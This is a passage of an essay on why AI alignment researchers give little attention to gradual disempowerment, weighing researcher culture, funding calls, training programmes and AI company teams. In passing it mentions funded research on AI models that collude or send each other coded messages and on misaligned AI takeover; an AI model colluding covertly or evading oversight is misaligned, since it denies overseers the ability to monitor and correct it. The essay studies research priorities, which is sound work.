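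Other readers explained their own choices. One thought that aligning AI and managing its use in a competitive world were both very important unsolved problems, but had "nothing intelligent to say" about the second. Another knew that power mattered but had decided to specialize in aligning a single system and leave the rest to governance researchers. Both had noticed structural problems and chosen other work because of what they could do well, although people who volunteer an explanation in public may not be typical.

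Comparing researchers by how they entered the field would better test whether culture matters. If it does, those who came through rationalism or effective altruism should give structural risk lower priority than equally skilled researchers from elsewhere who hold the same views about its size and tractability. Critch reports something similar, having found rationalists much harder to interest in the subject than other AI researchers with moral concerns. But by Christiano's estimate, those other researchers did less work on it than rationalists did. Both men relied on their own impressions, and people can be easy to interest in a subject without working on it. A survey could ask alignment researchers how they entered the field, how likely and how tractable they think each risk is, and how they divide their time. If researchers who gave the same estimates still divided their time differently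 depending on how they entered the field, that would be much better evidence of culture's influence than the field's history.

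## Do employers, funding and careers steer researchers away from it?

In February 2025, soon after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, Jan Kulveit described a year and a half of conversations about its argument. He had noticed that thoughtful people who could discuss other existential risks from AI kept passing over this one. He suggested several explanations, including the incentives of AI companies and funders, but said he didn't know what was really going on.

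Kulveit was one participant reporting what he had observed, and he had a stake in the paper. He called the account subjective and said his co-authors hadn't agreed on it, though they had sometimes noticed similar patterns. His claims about psychology are hard to check, but funders, training programmes and companies publish enough information to test some of his claims about incentives.

### What Kulveit noticed

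Kulveit called one pattern a "shell game", a term he borrowed from a critic of alignment plans. The critic had used it for plans in which the hard part always happens in a component nobody is examining. When Kulveit explained how automation could weaken people's economic power, the other person would answer that the state would redistribute the money. When he explained why the state might stop caring, they would appeal to democratic culture. If he then described how culture could drift, they might return to the economy or to better governance.

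Each answer is reasonable alone, but it is a mistake to treat the safeguards as independent, because AI could weaken all of them by making people less necessary. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 30% chance of failing to protect people's influence, and any one of them could make up for the failure of the other two. If the failures are independent, all three fail 2.7% of the time. Now suppose they can fail only if AI makes people unnecessary, which has a 37.5% chance of happening, and that each then independently has an 80% chance of failing. Each still fails 30% of the time, but all three fail together about 19% of the time. Someone who expects the state to step in therefore needs a reason to think it would still protect people's influence under the conditions that made the economy fail to do so.

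Kulveit called another pattern "the flinch". A researcher would follow the argument about jobs, then lose interest when it reached the state or culture. They would change the subject to a more familiar risk, or to a detail such as whether machines would ever give better massages than people. Other researchers decided that he was retelling a story they already knew about competition among many AI systems. Some said they would leave the problem to future AI.

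His third explanation was local incentives. He argued that engaging deeply with gradual disempowerment wasn't in a leading AI company's interest. Founders had set up these companies because they worried about power and technical risks, and planned to help by influencing how the technology developed. That influence may help much less if the damage comes from the economy and the state. As an example, he cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecasts progress in biology in detail but says little about the future economy beyond the need for a public conversation. The example is weak, because Amodei trained in biophysics and might have written the same essay without any such incentive.

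Kulveit thought that careers, grants and professional networks outside the companies had developed around older ideas about AI risk. He guessed that fewer than ten economists took gradual disempowerment seriously. He did not say that individual researchers had chosen badly.

### Avoidance or disagreement?

Several readers offered simpler explanations. One had stopped after the paper's executive summary because the scenario seemed unlikely. This reader expected faster progress, more concentrated power and more trouble aligning AI with any goal, and saw no reason to think the arguments would improve further on. Authors usually think such readers stopped for bad reasons, whether or not they did. Kulveit replied that he was describing how people responded when they did engage, and that most people ignore most arguments anyway.

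Another reader blamed the effort it takes to evaluate big theories about AI, most of which are bad. The reader had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still thought it was easy to misread. By this explanation, a prestigious endorsement would win over more people than making the arguments 50% better. This could keep people from considering a good argument even when they aren't flinching from it.

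A third reader thought that researchers knowingly preferred threats that seemed more real and "more shovel-ready". This reader wanted Kulveit to work through detailed examples, such as what a particular state might look like in five years, as pessimists about alignment had done for their scenarios. But every added event makes a story less likely. One reader who had written such a story put the chance of anything even roughly similar happening at 0.1%.

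One researcher admitted to an impulse to dismiss the problem, which shows that avoidance happens but not how often. Someone who disagrees with the argument should be able to summarize it fairly, name the premise they reject and revise their estimate of the risk if somebody answers their objection. If they keep finding new objections while their estimate stays the same, avoidance becomes a more likely explanation, though a person can have several good objections.

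An experiment would give better evidence. The experimenters could tell a random half of a group of alignment researchers that nobody was asking them to change jobs, then have the whole group read the same argument and estimate the risk. If the half who were told this gave higher estimates, the prospect of having to act was probably influencing the others. Another group could read a detailed scenario as well as the argument. If many more of them were persuaded, the reader who asked for detail was right that the argument needed it.

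### What funders would pay for

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered roughly $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, with more available for good applications. Two of the call's 21 research areas covered models that collude or send each other coded messages, but none covered the effects of AI on governments or the economy. Applicants could propose conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, but Open Philanthropy set a high bar for it and encouraged people to choose other topics if they could.

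Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew, which weren't necessarily the most important ones. It referred people with other ideas to a separate governance programme. That programme's later *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026, invited individuals and organizations to apply for funding to work on catastrophic AI risks. A political scientist could therefore apply to the same funder, but an alignment researcher reading the technical call would have found little encouragement to change subject.

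Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a similar fund, the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund has raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Anthropic is another backer. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* restricts the fund to risks from misaligned AI systems. Projects must help either stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions or design systems that don't attempt them. A study of how citizens lose leverage over a government that has obedient AI would apparently not qualify.

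The selection criteria may also favour technical work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for a well-defined problem, a plan that is realistic within the time and budget, and tangible results. Most funders want these things, but researchers can promise them more easily for an experiment on a model than for a study of political change. Still, the fund supported a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, who are designing institutions and incentives to help control AI systems.

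UK AISI has funded structural research through separate, smaller grants. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, describes seed grants of up to £200,000 for studying what happens when AI becomes embedded in systems such as healthcare and energy. The Alignment Project has nearly seven times as much money as the £4M awarded to these projects.

The largest sum comes from an AI company. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), Anthropic commits $200 million to outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. That is more than twice the Open Philanthropy call and the Alignment Project combined. Researchers could test long-term basic incomes, guaranteed jobs, or accounts that give citizens a share of AI's profits, and compare taxes that might pay for them.

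However, Anthropic plans mainly to make grants of $5–30 million, won't fund anything below $1 million, and accepts applications only from institutions, so an alignment researcher who wanted six months to think about gradual disempowerment couldn't use this funding. The five funding priorities are about work, income and public services. Some of the income trials would measure civic participation, which is relevant to citizens' influence, but none of the priorities is about whether a government that no longer needed workers would keep paying them.

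| Funding | Amount | Could structural work qualify? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety call, 2025 | about $40 million | Not among the listed areas | Open Philanthropy |
| Alignment Project, from 2025 | £27 million | Only if it helps to align or control AI systems | UK AISI |
| Systemic safety grants | about £4 million | Yes | Cummings |
| Economic Futures Research Fund, 2026 | $200 million | Yes, on work and income | Anthropic |

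Coefficient Giving has also begun funding work on AI's wider effects. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call for research and policy work on health and wellbeing as AI advances, particularly in poorer countries.

So by mid-2026 there was plenty of money for some structural questions, but the technical funding calls mostly excluded them. We can't tell why from these documents. Funders may have pushed researchers towards work on misalignment, or researchers may have convinced funders that misalignment was the most urgent problem.

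### Which careers are open to newcomers

MATS, the training programme for new alignment researchers, offers a choice of seven tracks in winter 2027, according to its *Find your fit in AI safety research*. The empirical track, for experiments on models, lists 37 mentors or groups of mentors, while the strategy and forecasting track lists seven. These figures don't give each subject's share of places, because mentors take different numbers of fellows and some appear under several tracks.

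Even so, newcomers who want to work on structural risk can now find a mentor through the MATS programme. Its descriptions of strategy projects include one group that works on policy and technical remedies for gradual disempowerment, focusing on the loss of economic power and on the "intelligence curse", the idea that AI wealth could free a state from needing its people, as oil wealth can. Another group adapts economic theories of politics to a world where machine minds compete with human ones, and a third studies how a legislature could supervise a government that uses AI.

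It is harder to see where researchers interested in structural risk would find jobs. MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 graduates work on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI and Redwood Research. Most of the employers it names are better known for studying models than institutions, except RAND, a policy research organization. But we can't tell what graduates work on from their employer alone, since someone at Anthropic might study labour markets.

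Hiring practices probably widen the gap. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors held back growth even when money was available. Employers therefore relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they already trusted. For technical jobs, they mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an established research agenda.

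A field with only a few dozen people, such as research on power concentration, has few senior researchers to supervise or recommend newcomers and few established agendas for them to join. A newcomer might rank gradual disempowerment first and still take a technical job because one is available. This is an inference from what the interviewees said about hiring in general, as they didn't discuss this case.

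In 2025, MATS surveyed 123 graduates, who credited a stronger résumé, professional connections or a mentor's reference a total of 75 times, and better research skills 32 times. Graduates who were doing well were probably more likely to respond. A researcher who switches to structural risk may have to rebuild much of their professional reputation among economists or political scientists.

The same people help shape both training and funding. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, and its technical grantmakers mentor fellows there. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the fellows may write part of a future funding call. Fellows who mostly know technical work may write calls for more of it. But fellows also assess how neglected possible projects are and look for people to take them on, so they could direct money to structural work too.

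### What happened to company teams

OpenAI's record gives Kulveit's explanation some support. Fortune reported in October 2024 that the company was disbanding its AGI Readiness team and moving its staff elsewhere. OpenAI later closed a seven-person team that promoted its mission of benefiting all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist but had left by August 2026.

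OpenAI has reorganized technical safety as well. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) mentions the end of Superalignment, which worked on aligning very capable AI. It also relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which the company denies. Someone worried about job security would have had reason to avoid both technical safety and structural work, so the closures don't show that OpenAI singled out structural research.

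A dispute over publishing at OpenAI is more direct evidence. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, left in September 2025 after complaining that the economic research team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm", according to a WIRED report summarized in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED's anonymous sources said the company had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, and that this contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI says it had only expanded the team's scope, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. If the sources are right, OpenAI researchers could expect more trouble publishing bad news about jobs than good news.

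Yet many of OpenAI's technical staff have chosen to work on social questions. Adrian Ecoffet, a research scientist there, told The Deep View that about three dozen researchers helped write the company's paper on industrial policy (*Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal*). They formed working groups on how to spread AI's economic benefits and make society more resilient. OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own research. This work may serve the company's purposes, since it has an interest in how governments respond to AI.

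Anthropic has expanded its research on structural risk. It combined three teams into the Anthropic Institute, which launched with about 30 people (The Decoder, *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*). Not all of them study structural risk, since one team tests what models can do in areas such as hacking. Anthropic also hired Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social effects at OpenAI.

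In its May 2026 agenda, Anthropic (2026) asks whether workers can keep their power, how to share AI's gains, and what happens to public beliefs when many people consult the same few models. It also asks whether companies and governments could slow AI's spread through particular industries, which could be costly for a company that sells AI. These questions cover parts of gradual disempowerment, especially in the economy and culture. The agenda has much less on what would keep governments answerable to citizens they no longer needed.

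Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. Its advertisement for a chief AGI economist mentioned "the distribution of power and resources", according to Business Today (2026). In June 2026, it advertised for a social scientist to study the world after AGI, and listed political institutions among the suitable backgrounds (DeepMind, 2026). Applicants also needed two years' experience of machine-learning or AI research, which few political scientists have.

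One reader of Kulveit's account doubted that such teams matter, because they seem to have almost no influence on their employers' decisions. Anthropic says its institute will shape what the company does. It would be easier to judge who is right if Anthropic published a case in which the institute's findings had delayed or changed a product.

### How much do incentives explain?

Many researchers outside the companies make similar choices to those inside, which suggests that company interests aren't the main cause. MATS's technical mentors include university researchers and people at Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, UK AISI and LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the paper's most persistent critics, works at Redwood. Non-profits may depend on funders who favour technical work, but UK AISI is part of the British government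 and has its own budget.

Some people with a financial interest in AI have also accepted the argument. One reader said a fairly senior employee at a large technology company, whose job now depended on AI, had sent them the paper's website with an alarmed message. Some technical researchers also move to structural questions. Botvinick, who once directed research at DeepMind, came to Anthropic's work on the rule of law from a fellowship at Yale Law School. These individual cases don't show how many others would like to make the same move but can't find a job.

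Incentives probably explain much of what newcomers do, because newcomers need a mentor, a salary and someone to recommend them, and technical research offers more of all three. Incentives probably explain less about why established researchers consider misaligned takeover the greater danger. Both judgments are inferred from the pattern of grants and jobs, since nobody has tracked researchers who considered structural work and turned it down.

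Incentives may also influence which structural questions researchers study. Companies now spend heavily on research into jobs and income, and much less visibly on research into how to limit their own power or keep states dependent on citizens. The first kind of research can help a company reassure governments and the public, while the second could lead to limits on its business. Another, innocent explanation is that economists already know how to run trials of income payments, but nobody yet knows how to test what happens when a state doesn't need its people.

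The new money makes it possible to test the incentive explanation. If salaries and grants were holding alignment researchers back, more of them should move to questions about work and income over the next two or three years, while interest in the political side of gradual disempowerment should grow more slowly. If few move even when suitable jobs are open, their skills and their views about the risks probably matter more than incentives.
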